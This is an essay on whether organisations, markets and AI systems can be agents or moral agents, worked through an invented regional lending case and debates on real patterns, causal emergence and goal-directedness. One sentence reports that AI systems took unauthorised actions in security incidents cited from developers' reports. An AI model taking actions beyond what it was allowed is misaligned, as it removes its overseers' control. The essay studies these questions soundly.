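# Agency and Moral Responsibility at Different Scales, and What They Mean for AI Risk Analysis

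## What it means to place agency at a scale

Agency, in the broadest philosophical sense, is the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry starts with this definition, then turns to the standard view, which ties action to intention. Discussions of agency usually take a single human being as the agent, but in everyday speech people also say that a company hid a defect, a state broke a treaty, or the markets lost patience with a government. The question of scale is whether any of these statements is literally true, that is, whether something made up of many people, or of people and machines, can be an agent in its own right. Philosophers have argued about this for more than a century, mostly about nations and companies. Some AI risk researchers have recently taken up the question because the harm they worry about might come from many systems and institutions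 acting together.

### One loan, one bank, one market

Suppose that five banks make nearly all the small-business loans in a region, and that all five license the same automated scoring system from one supplier. The software reads an applicant's financial record and returns a number. Below a certain cut-off, the bank declines. (The case is invented, and so are its figures.)

A baker applies for a loan to buy an oven. Her score is just below the cut-off, and her bank turns her down. Described as a single decision, the case includes only her record, the score, the cut-off, and perhaps a loan officer who could have overridden the result but didn't. We would want to know whether the record was accurate and whether she would have repaid the loan.

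A description of the bank as a whole includes the baker only as one refusal in the refusal rate. It also includes a board that chose to license the software, a credit committee that picked the cut-off, and a yearly comparison of the defaults the software predicted with those that happened.

A description of the whole credit market also leaves out the committee. It includes totals and how closely the five banks' decisions move together, which can't be found in any single bank's books. Suppose 100,000 people in the region would repay a loan, each applies to all five banks, and each bank's scoring wrongly rejects one in ten of them. If the banks used separate systems with unrelated errors, the chance of all five rejecting the same person would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about one person in the region would be rejected everywhere. If they shared a single system and a single cut-off, all five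 would reject the same 10,000 people. Each bank wrongly rejects 10,000 people under either arrangement, so its own error rate is the same.

The contrast would be less stark in practice, because banks with separate software still use much the same credit files, so their mistakes would partly overlap.

### The terms

*Scale* is the size and grain at which someone describes a system, such as a person, an organisation or a whole society. Two descriptions of the entire credit market differ in grain, and therefore in scale, if one goes loan by loan and the other gives only totals.

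An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is well explained by its having aims, information about its surroundings, and the ability to act on both. This is close to the philosopher Christian List's definition, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises as requiring states that represent how things are, states that encode how the entity would like things to be, and a capacity to interact with the environment on the basis of both. The baker clearly qualifies. The bank plausibly does too, since it has forecasts, a profit target and the power to lend or refuse. The bank is also the standard example of what philosophers call a *group agent*, an organised collective with a procedure that forms its own judgements and decisions. The scoring software is harder to classify, because it takes in information, but one can explain the number it returns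 from the formula alone, without mentioning an aim.

The credit market is a *society-wide pattern*, a persisting regularity in the behaviour of many people or systems that has no decision procedure of its own. No board or meeting decides what the market will do. Whether some such patterns are nevertheless agents depends on the test, and some tests are stricter than List's. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require, among other things, that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings rather than rely on an observer to draw the boundary.

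A *moral agent* can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and others can fairly blame it or hold it to duties. The loan officer is a moral agent, so if she notices that the baker's record contains somebody else's debts and lets the refusal stand, she has done something wrong. People have long disagreed about whether the bank itself could be a moral agent, distinct from its staff, and the law doesn't settle the question. Fourie separates moral agency, which concerns inner motivation, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. A bank owns property, signs contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name, but this is evidence only of legal agency.

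A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can be blamed. The baker is both a moral patient and a moral agent, while her newborn son is only a patient. If the bank collapses, its depositors and staff lose money and jobs, and most people would count those losses without adding a further one suffered by the bank. Someone who thought a bank might have experiences would be less sure. *Part IV* of The Shape of Experience, a self-published online book, leaves that possibility open for large collectives generally. Whether something can do wrong and whether it can be wronged are therefore separate questions, even though the answer to both is yes for an adult human.

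The last two terms concern standards. A *survival norm* comes from what a system needs in order to continue existing. The bank must hold enough capital to absorb its bad loans, and a year in which it does so is, in that respect, a good one. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, says more generally that a self-maintaining network's continued existence defines what counts as success or failure for it. The paper adds that this alone is not agency in the strong sense, which also involves acting in light of what has not happened yet. The idea belongs to the study of organisms, so applying it to a bank is an extension. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) reports that several schools of cognitive science now regard a naturalistic account of norms as essential to understanding how living things adapt.

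A *moral norm* is a standard of right and wrong that binds an agent whatever its own aims. The rule against turning people down because of their religion binds the bank's managers, and the bank too if it is a moral agent, even when obeying it costs money. Survival norms and moral norms can conflict. For example, a bank in trouble might save itself by refusing every applicant from one poor district.

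Part I of *The Shape of Experience* offers a way to bring the two closer, by proposing that any system has something like a "proto-obligation" to stay within the conditions it can survive. On this account, persistence alone creates no obligation, and value arises only once a system has a model of itself and begins to feel movement towards or away from its own dissolution as bad or good. As the paper acknowledges, this step depends entirely on the thesis that experience is identical to a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure, which is contested. Even if the thesis is true, it gives moral weight only to systems that feel something, so for a bank that feels nothing, a survival norm is just a fact about what keeps it operating.

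### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says the credit market "decided" to shut out 10,000 people, and that regulators should therefore worry about the market, has made at least four claims.

1. Existence: the large-scale pattern is real, and is more than a convenient way of adding up loans.
2. Agency: the pattern is an agent.
3. Moral agency: the pattern can recognise moral reasons, and others can fairly blame it.
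4. Risk focus: people who analyse risk should direct their attention to the pattern, and not only to its parts.

It is tempting to read the list as a staircase, with each claim carrying the reader up to the next. It isn't one.

A pattern can exist without being an agent. The Shape of Experience gives the example of a language, which structures what its speakers say, is hard for any one of them to change, and outlasts them all. The book groups language with dress codes, as a pattern that lasts because deviating puts people at a disadvantage, without anything acting to prevent deviation. Similarly, in the lending case, if credit in the region shrinks each time the supplier tightens its formula, a forecaster can rely on that pattern even if nobody intends it.

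Animals can be agents without being moral agents. A cat stalking a bird has an aim, information and the means to act, but sensible people don't hold it guilty. An organisation could also be an agent of this kind. Imagine a bank whose decision rules consider only expected profit and expected legal penalties. It might open branches in the right towns and respond shrewdly to its rivals, but a complaint that it had refused a customer unfairly would affect its decisions only by making a lawsuit more likely. Its staff would still be moral agents, but the bank's own decision procedure could not give moral reasons any weight of their own.

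Even if an ordinary bank is a full moral agent, it may not be what a risk analyst should study. Perhaps the bank refused credit to the baker and thousands like her because its supplier's software reads a missing tax record as an income of zero. In that case, preventing the next wrongful refusal requires finding that line of code. The bank's moral standing matters afterwards, when people ask who should apologise and pay.

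The claim about risk might also be true where the claims about agency and moral agency are both false. Even if the credit market has no goals and bears no guilt, a supervisor who inspected the five banks one at a time would find five tolerable error rates and miss the 10,000 people whom no bank will serve. The supervisor still needs the existence claim, or something close to it, because there must be a real correlation to examine.

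The Shape of Experience lists four claims about what it calls coordination agents, such as religions, nations and markets: that they exist, that some of them function as agents, that observers in a certain frame of mind perceive them as agent-like, and that some might be conscious. Its author warns that treating these claims as one is the main cause of both overclaiming and dismissal. The warning is a good one, and it also applies to moral agency, which is not on the list, since a reader could accept all four claims and still have no argument that a market can be guilty.

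Writers on AI differ in how much agency they assume at larger scales when they make claims about risk. *Part V* of The Shape of Experience replaces the question of whether AI will be dangerous with the question of which "agentic patterns" will emerge from AI, humans and institutions, and whether the conditions those patterns need to survive will fit with human flourishing. This wording assumes agency at the larger scale before any analysis of risk begins. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* does not make this assumption. It treats markets, democracies and bureaucracies as social technologies that compress what many people know and want into a usable summary, such as a price or an election result, and that also shape what individuals know and decide. It describes influence in both directions at the scale of a society without calling the market an agent.

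### Scale-relative and scale-free

A property is *scale-relative* if whether something has it depends on the scale of description. For example, a cup of water has a temperature, but a single molecule does not. If agency is scale-relative, the question "is there an agent here?" has no answer until someone specifies a scale. In the lending case, the answer might be yes for the baker and the bank but no for the market.

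Agency can be relative to scale without being arbitrary. Once someone has picked out the bank, whether aims and information explain what it does depends on the bank. But observers can pick out systems badly. Barandiaran and colleagues mention a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp, which someone might call a "workplace" system even though nothing holds the items together except their usefulness to whoever groups them.

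A theory of agency is *scale-free* if its concepts apply in the same form at every scale. *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), calls for a theory of this kind to describe agents composed of smaller agents. Objects at different levels must be of the same type. As an example of failure, the essay gives a formalism in which agents vote and the result is a "contract", which could not itself take part in another vote. If the five banks founded an association and voted on a lending code, a formalism like that could describe the vote, but it would need new concepts to treat the association as one party in a negotiation with the government.

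A scale-free theory can give different answers at different scales. List's definition doesn't refer to size, so we can apply it unchanged to the baker, the bank and the market and get a different result for each.

What a scale-free vocabulary does risk is covering different things with one word. The Shape of Experience describes normativity, the property of there being better and worse, as accumulating all the way from physics to culture:

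$$N(\sigma) = \int_0^{\sigma} \frac{\partial N}{\partial \sigma'}\, d\sigma', \qquad \frac{\partial N}{\partial \sigma'} > 0$$

Here σ is the scale and N(σ) is the amount of normativity present at that scale. The integral is nearly a truism, since it makes the total equal to the sum of its increments. The inequality is the substantive claim, because it means that every step up in scale adds normativity. On this picture, the energy gradients of chemistry and the explicit ethics of a culture are smaller and larger amounts of a single quantity. The equation puts survival norms and moral norms on one axis without giving a reason, and anyone who distinguishes the two will want one.

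### Where the question comes from

Much of the modern debate began as an argument about guilt. The sociologist Max Weber had already rejected collective responsibility in 1914. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), he argued that nobody can tell a genuinely collective action from the identical actions of many persons, and that groups cannot think or form intentions. The matter became urgent after the Second World War, when, as Fourie recounts, several commentators held the German people as a group responsible for the war's atrocities. The philosopher H. D. Lewis replied in 1948 that only individuals bear moral responsibility, and called collective responsibility "barbarous".

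In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), Hannah Arendt replied to a paper by Joel Feinberg and endorsed a distinction between responsibility and guilt that partly eases this dispute. People can be responsible, and may be liable, for things they have not done, but they are guilty only if they took part. So a citizen who took no part in a crime may still have to help pay for the damage.

The same question arises for companies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists toxic waste spills, corporate fraud and unsafe products among the harms that lead people to speak of collective moral responsibility. Such harms are seldom the work of one employee. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of its staff into a decision of the corporation. Critics answered that every act still originates in some member.

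A newer strand sets blame aside and considers forward-looking responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as concerning what an agent should do to remedy a harm and keep it from recurring. This suits the five banks fairly well, because there may be no one at fault for the 10,000 refusals. There may also be no existing body with the power to correct them. The encyclopedia raises the general question of whether people in that situation have a duty to create a collective body that could act.

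AI has revived the subject in two ways. One line of work starts with single systems whose behaviour is hard to attribute to anyone. Fourie cites security incidents, reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, and observes that no one has attributed those actions to a particular agent, whether the company as a collective or the developers who set up the tests. The other starts with groups. The essay *why ensuring flourishing is not about alignment* aims to frame the most extreme proposed AI risks at the level of a "superorganism", its working label for a human group, and looks for remedies in the design choices through which individuals affect what the group does.

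## When a large-scale pattern is real, and when it is an agent

Anyone who calls a human group a superorganism, or talks about what "the credit market" does, assumes that the group or market is more than a list of its members. This assumption needs a test, preferably one that doesn't presuppose aims or intentions.

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991). He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it bit by bit, even if nobody has found that description. For example, any picture made of 900 black or white dots can be described dot by dot in 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars, a description like "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88" takes far fewer bits.

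Noise weakens a pattern gradually. If a random quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, an ideal code still needs only about 730 bits. If half of them do, the code saves nothing, and the picture no longer contains bars even if the printer began with some.

Dennett also points out that naming a picture "F" does not by itself compress it, because a scheme with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. Similarly, blaming a fall in lending on "market sentiment" does not shorten the description unless the listener can learn something about other months or other banks from the phrase.

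The test gives a definite answer for the five banks in the lending example. Each bank wrongly refuses one in ten of the 100,000 people who would repay. An ideal code needs about 0.47 bits per decision to record these mistakes, or about 46,900 bits per bank. If the banks use unrelated scoring systems, the full record takes five such lists, or about 234,500 bits. If they share one system and one cut-off, the record needs only one list and a note that the other four are identical. This saves nearly 188,000 bits, and the saving measures the market-wide pattern.

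A pattern doesn't have to keep the same parts. Dennett's main example is mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule determines the grid's next state: a cell with exactly three live neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. Under this rule, a certain arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The cells themselves don't move, so the glider is soon made of entirely different cells, much as a bank can outlast all of its original staff. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders, and of the "eaters" that destroy them, can predict much of what the grid will do without calculating every cell, though stray debris may make the prediction wrong.

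Two people can also find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and expects many errors, and Brown, who finds some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown is wrong less often but does more work for each bet, and both make money. A bank supervisor faces the same trade-off, and a rough model of the regional market may serve her better than a loan-by-loan simulation that takes a month to run. Dennett observes that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, though some people have by selling them.

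### What exists depends on the scale

Dennett wanted to defend the reality of beliefs. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross applied his idea to everything that the sciences describe. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a later restatement, Ladyman says that to exist is to be a real pattern, meaning an indispensable part of generalisations that predict and explain.

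This makes existence relative to scale. Ladyman's example is a gas. Under Boyle's law, a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. The law holds approximately for hydrogen, helium and ordinary air, but only when the volume changes slowly. If a vast container holds just a few particles, the particles are still there, but there is no gas for the law to describe. Similarly, with three applicants and two banks, there are only a few individual cases, and the refusal rate predicts nothing.

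The number of particles needed for Boyle's law to hold is a fact about particles. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, similarly reads Dennett as saying that patterns exist objectively because of mathematical facts about how far data can be compressed.

Ladyman thinks that the Game of Life is a misleading example in some respects. The grid has a bottom level that fixes everything else, whereas he and Ross do not assume that nature has one. Gliders also show up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept that an object exists once it shows up in several independent kinds. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain the rock and fossil record, and the idea gained acceptance when magnetic data from the ocean floor supported it. The 10,000 people whom no bank will serve would pass this stricter test if they also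 showed up outside the banks' files, for example in a rise in borrowing from pawnbrokers.

Critics have challenged Ladyman and Ross's broader metaphysics. Elder-Vass (2025), in *Segmenting Ontology*, argues that they draw conclusions from interpretations of quantum mechanics and then extend those conclusions to everything. A review of *Every Thing Must Go* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book ranks relations above objects but supplies no language that could describe relations without referring to objects. A reader can accept both criticisms and still keep the book's point about scale, because the examples of the gas and the refusal rate don't depend on quantum mechanics or on any view about what is most fundamental.

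### Effective information

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a large-scale description of a system can be more than a convenient shorthand, because it sometimes captures stronger causal relations than the detailed description behind it. They compared the two by *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system with fewer variables that each group together many detailed states. They measured causal strength by *effective information*.

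To calculate it, one imagines setting the system to each of its n states, with equal weight on each, and checks how much each setting changes the probabilities of what comes next:

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}, \qquad q_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

Here p_ij is the probability that state j follows when someone has set the system to state i, and q_j is the average of p_ij over all the settings i. EI is zero if the setting makes no difference to what follows, and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, if every state leads with certainty to a different successor.

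Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it jumps at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3, and from state 4 it stays in state 4. Averaged over the four settings, every state has a probability of 1/4 of coming next. Setting the system to state 1, 2 or 3 raises three of those probabilities from 1/4 to 1/3, which contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Setting it to state 4 raises one probability from 1/4 to 1, which contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. So

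$$EI_{\text{detailed}} = \frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and rename state 4 as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Each has an average probability of 1/2, so each setting contributes log₂ 2, which is 1 bit:

$$EI_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1 + 1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The merged description has fewer states but more effective information, because the random shuffling among the first three states now happens inside A, where it no longer counts as uncertainty. *Emergence* (2025), a review, defines causal emergence as the difference in effective information between the two levels. Here that difference is 0.19 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of such measures, gives thermodynamics as a typical case, because describing molecular collisions requires probabilities, while pressure and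 temperature follow concise, exact equations.

*Emergence* reports that Klein and colleagues applied the measure to protein interaction networks from over 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The review adds that an analyst must choose the coarse-graining beforehand, and that large systems require a lot of computation. The number of possible groupings grows very quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten.

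### Two objections to the gain

The four-state example has a weak spot. Giving A and B equal weight means setting the system to state 4 half of the time, whereas the detailed calculation did so only a quarter of the time. With the original weights, A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4, and the merged description yields

$$\frac{3}{4}\times 0.415 + \frac{1}{4}\times 2 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

So the gain disappears. It also disappears if we change the weights in the detailed description instead. With a weight of 1/2 on state 4 and 1/6 on each of the others, the four-state description also yields exactly 1 bit. This follows a general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, which implies that merging states can never increase this quantity as long as the underlying weights stay the same. Critics can fairly say that the uniform distribution over interventions produces the 0.19-bit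 gain.

*Consilience in Causation* replies by testing a set of measures of causation under several intervention distributions. It found instances of causal emergence on every measure, and more of it where the detailed description was noisier. A simple measure, chosen here for illustration, shows how this could happen. It measures how much a state raises the probability of a particular successor, compared with the alternatives. State 1 is followed by state 1 with probability 1/3, so it can't raise that probability by more than 1/3, whatever weights the alternatives get. A is always followed by A, and B is never followed by A, so A raises the probability of A by 1.

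*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) uses integrated information, a measure of a system's intrinsic cause-effect power, and treats groups of elements as black boxes with only their inputs and outputs visible. The larger scale can score higher on that measure too. These results answer the objection that causal emergence exists only because of uniform weights, but they don't restore the 0.19 bits of effective information.

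A sceptic can accept all of this and still find the large-scale cause redundant. State 1 also leads with certainty to some state in A, so the detailed description already contained everything that makes A reliable. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes this general position as the "null hypothesis" of reductionism. On this view, the fine detail contains all the information, compression can never add to it, and people need large-scale descriptions only because their computing power is limited. If so, the credit market causes nothing beyond what individual loan decisions already cause.

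Hoel revised his theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, answers the redundancy objection by separating prediction from causation. In principle, one could predict a thermostat's reading from the motion of every particle in the room, but that would be a poor way to understand what causes the reading. The revised theory also goes beyond picking the better of two levels. Most possible groupings, such as a random grouping of a computer's logic gates, are worthless, so a theory should identify the scales that matter causally and quantify what they contribute.

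How convincing Hoel's reply is depends on what "cause" means. If a cause must exert a force beyond those of its parts, the reply doesn't help, because A exerts none. If a cause is whatever would have to change for the outcome to change, the case for large-scale causes is stronger. In Dennett's everyday example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the lettering matters less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean.

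In the lending case, suppose a supervisor makes the five banks replace their shared software with five unrelated systems that are just as inaccurate. No bank's error rate changes, yet the number of people refused by all five banks falls from 10,000 to about one. The reductionist is right that this improvement consists entirely of particular loan decisions. But to achieve it, the supervisor has to change how the banks' errors relate to one another, which isn't a property of any single bank. For risk analysis, that is probably enough to count this relationship as a cause.

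### Explaining a system by its aims

A glider is a real pattern too, but it has no desires. Dennett's test for agency is more specific, because attributing beliefs and aims to the system must help to predict what it does. He distinguishes three ways of making predictions. One can apply the laws of nature to the system's parts (the *physical stance*), assume that the system will work as designed (the *design stance*), or treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to do what makes sense given them (the *intentional stance*).

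Predicting from a large-scale pattern can take far less computation than tracking its parts. We can easily predict that a person will duck when a brick comes flying, though nobody could do so by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. The Game of Life offers a purer case, because a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. A spectator who knows this can predict how the grid will change by looking for a good chess move, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or debris damages the machine.

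Treating a bank as having aims helps to predict what it will do. If its funding costs rise, we can expect a bank that aims for profit to charge higher interest rates and make fewer marginal loans. The same aim helps to predict how it will respond when a rival leaves town or a regulator bans one of its fees, even if the forecaster has never met the credit committee. By contrast, saying that the credit market wants higher rates doesn't improve the forecast, because supply and demand already imply that rates rise when funds are scarce.

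Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats pocket calculators in the same way. Describing one as trying to get its sums right doesn't improve our predictions, because there is no state that it continually seeks out or maintains. His minimal standard for having a goal is that a system aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains it despite disturbances. An interest rate that drifts back to its old level after a shock might seem to meet this standard, but so might a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Finding a new route when the old one is blocked would be stronger evidence of a goal, as when a bank replaces the banned fee with another charge.

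Dung adds four dimensions of agency: autonomy, efficacy, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. A bank with a five-year strategy does well on long-term planning. Its efficacy is less clear, because Dung defines efficacy as affecting the world without someone else's mediation, and everything a bank does outside its software is done through people. If its staff are part of the bank, though, they don't count as someone else.

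Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the comparison of stances into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a *device* directly, by the outputs that follow from its inputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between the two descriptions in light of the behaviour that someone has observed:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{device}\mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})} \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid \text{device})}$$

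In an invented example, an analyst watches a bank reset its cut-off ten times. Each change had a probability of 0.8 if the bank seeks profit and 0.5 if it follows a fixed formula. Ten changes multiply the odds in favour of an agent by (0.8/0.5)¹⁰, or about 110. An analyst who started at 20 to 1 against is now at about 5.5 to 1 in favour, while a colleague who started at 1,000 to 1 against is still at about 9 to 1 against. After twenty such changes, the factor is about 12,000, and both analysts favour the agent hypothesis. Starting assumptions therefore matter less as evidence comes in, provided the analysts agree on which hypotheses they are comparing.

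### The enactivist conditions

Enactivists ground agency in the biological organisation of living systems rather than in predictive usefulness. According to Fourie's summary, their most widely used definition, from Barandiaran and colleagues, has three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For *individuality*, the system must draw its own boundary. For *normativity*, it must have its own survival norms. For *interactional asymmetry*, it must actively regulate its exchange with its surroundings, and do so more than the surroundings do.

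These conditions are hard to satisfy. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied them to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

A bank partly meets these conditions for agency. It decides whom to hire and which branches to keep, but company law settles much of what belongs to it. It has a survival norm because it must stay solvent, but a regulator sets its capital requirement and a government may step in if the bank falls short. It most clearly meets the asymmetry condition, since it chooses which risks to take on and on what terms. A strict enactivist would probably still refuse to call it an agent, because a bank doesn't produce and repair itself as an organism does.

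The credit market does much worse. The people who compile the statistics decide where the region ends and which lenders count. Lending can fall by half without the market failing by any standard of its own. And because borrowers and lenders are both part of the market, it is hard to identify anything outside it with which it would regulate an exchange.

### Frames

Enactivists want facts about the system alone to determine whether it is an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such facts are never enough. The paper approaches the question from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. It splits the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties and claims that each depends on a *reference frame*, the choices an observer makes before judging whether a system is an agent, such as where the system's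 boundary lies and what counts as its goal.

- **Individuality.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Software raises the same problem. An engineer can place a learning program's random-number generator inside the agent or outside it, and Abel and colleagues cite a result that such choices change basic quantities, including which behaviour is optimal.
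- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls to a wrecking ball doesn't knock itself over. Kenton and colleagues devised a way to find agents in a causal model, and they note that its answer depends on which variables the model includes.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees looks like a device whose goal is 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour at all, so behaviour alone can't reveal what a system is after.
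- **Adaptivity.** A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. If any change in output counts as adapting, the rule adapts; if only a change in the rule counts, it doesn't.

The bank and the market leave an observer with different amounts of room for these choices.

| Choice | One bank | The credit market |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Staff, capital and charter, with or without the supplier's software | The five banks alone, or also pawnbrokers, borrowers and the regulator |
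| Source of action | The committee, if the model has a variable for its choice of cut-off; otherwise the refusals seem to come from the software | The banks' separate decisions, on most choices of variables |
| Goal | Profit, market share or solvency, each of which rules out some behaviour | "Matching savers with borrowers", which fits almost any outcome |
| Adaptivity | Scoring each new applicant, or only revising the cut-off | Prices that move daily, with nobody to revise how they move |

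Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary in the sense that the system alone doesn't determine which to make. This doesn't imply that anything is an agent if one likes. They leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. One candidate they mention is Dennett's principle of preferring the frame that predicts or explains best. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and offer neither an exact definition of a frame nor a proof.

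The vocabulary comes from physics, where frame-dependence is harmless. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the platform, and both facts are objective. Physicists also have rules for converting descriptions between frames, but Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who shared much of Dennett's approach, compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thinks instead that two interpretations can be reliable over the long run and still make opposite predictions in a crucial case, with no deeper fact to determine which one captured the person's real beliefs.

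Suppose one analyst thinks the bank seeks profit and another thinks it defends its market share. Each predicts the bank's behavior correctly nine times out of ten. When a recession comes, the first expects the bank to cut lending and the second expects it to hold on to its customers. Whoever is wrong can blame the error on noise, as both have done before. Dennett acknowledges that an interpretation is wrong if it survives only with ever more far-fetched excuses. Otherwise, he accepts that the choice between the two interpretations is a practical one.

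So some indeterminacy remains, but much less than the word "arbitrary" suggests. The two analysts disagree about what the bank wants, but both find that treating it as wanting something helps them predict what it does. An analyst can find an agent in the credit market only by choosing a boundary and a goal for the purpose of finding one. A reasonable rule of thumb is to trust an attribution of agency more when it holds across the frames that predict well, and by that standard the bank is a much better candidate than the market.

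### Measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system's behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the system is optimising for that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores lowest.

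Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese optimally. The same is true if the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting an outcome depends on how one sets up the model. They also concede that such problems have technical remedies. Everitt and colleagues, for example, first estimate a system's capabilities and then check how far it uses them for the task.

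The granularity of a goal is harder to determine. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same run through the maze fits all three. The bank might want profit, profit this year, or profit within the law.

Their case of two mice is more relevant to scale. The measure assumes that other agents' decisions have no causal effect on what the agent is pursuing. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Banks in one market are in the same position, so a supervisor who scored each bank's goal-directedness separately would be using the measure where its central assumption fails.

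It is unclear whether looking inside the system avoids these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is too narrow to support that claim. It used simple synthetic tasks and raw weights, whereas the study they were criticising, by Xu and Rivera, used activations, the values inside a network while it is running. A goal that can't be detected in the weights might be detectable in the activations.

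In reply to the general thesis, Dung says that minimal goal-directedness consists of objective patterns of behaviour, which the intentional stance makes it possible to see, so it doesn't exist only relative to an interpreter. The betting argument supports him. Once an analyst has fixed the boundary of the bank, the aim to test and the rival hypotheses, they can find out whether the aim predicts better than its rivals by counting hits and misses. A second analyst who makes the same choices will get the same count.

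Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They say that a score indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and they don't object to using such scores in suitable settings. That fit can still be objective, as it is between a key and a lock. But they deny that a high score reveals a goal the system has independently of any model, and on current evidence they seem right about both organisations and AI systems.

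The denial matters in practice when conditions change. "Profit" and "profit within the law" may predict a bank's past behaviour equally well if breaking the law has never been profitable. If the legislature then cuts the penalty for discriminatory lending to almost nothing, the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and a supervisor can't tell from the bank's record, however long, which to believe.

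## How members' judgements and aims combine into those of a group

The bank is the best candidate so far for an agent larger than a person. But its judgements have to come from people, and combining several people's judgements is harder than it sounds. A committee that votes can reach contradictory judgements even when each member's own judgements are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a furniture maker applies for a loan that is too large for the scoring software, and offers her warehouse as collateral. The bank's policy is to lend if she can repay and the collateral is sound, and otherwise to refuse. Three members of the credit committee study the file and vote. (This case is invented too.)

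| | Can she repay? | Is the collateral sound? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent. Ben refuses because of the warehouse, and Clara because of the furniture maker's income. But the committee as a whole holds that the furniture maker can repay, that the collateral is sound, that these two conditions are enough to justify the loan, and that the bank should refuse it. This happens because different majorities accept the two premises, and only Ana belongs to both.

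The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, using a case in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922. Lawyers call the problem the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that tries to give reasons for what it does.

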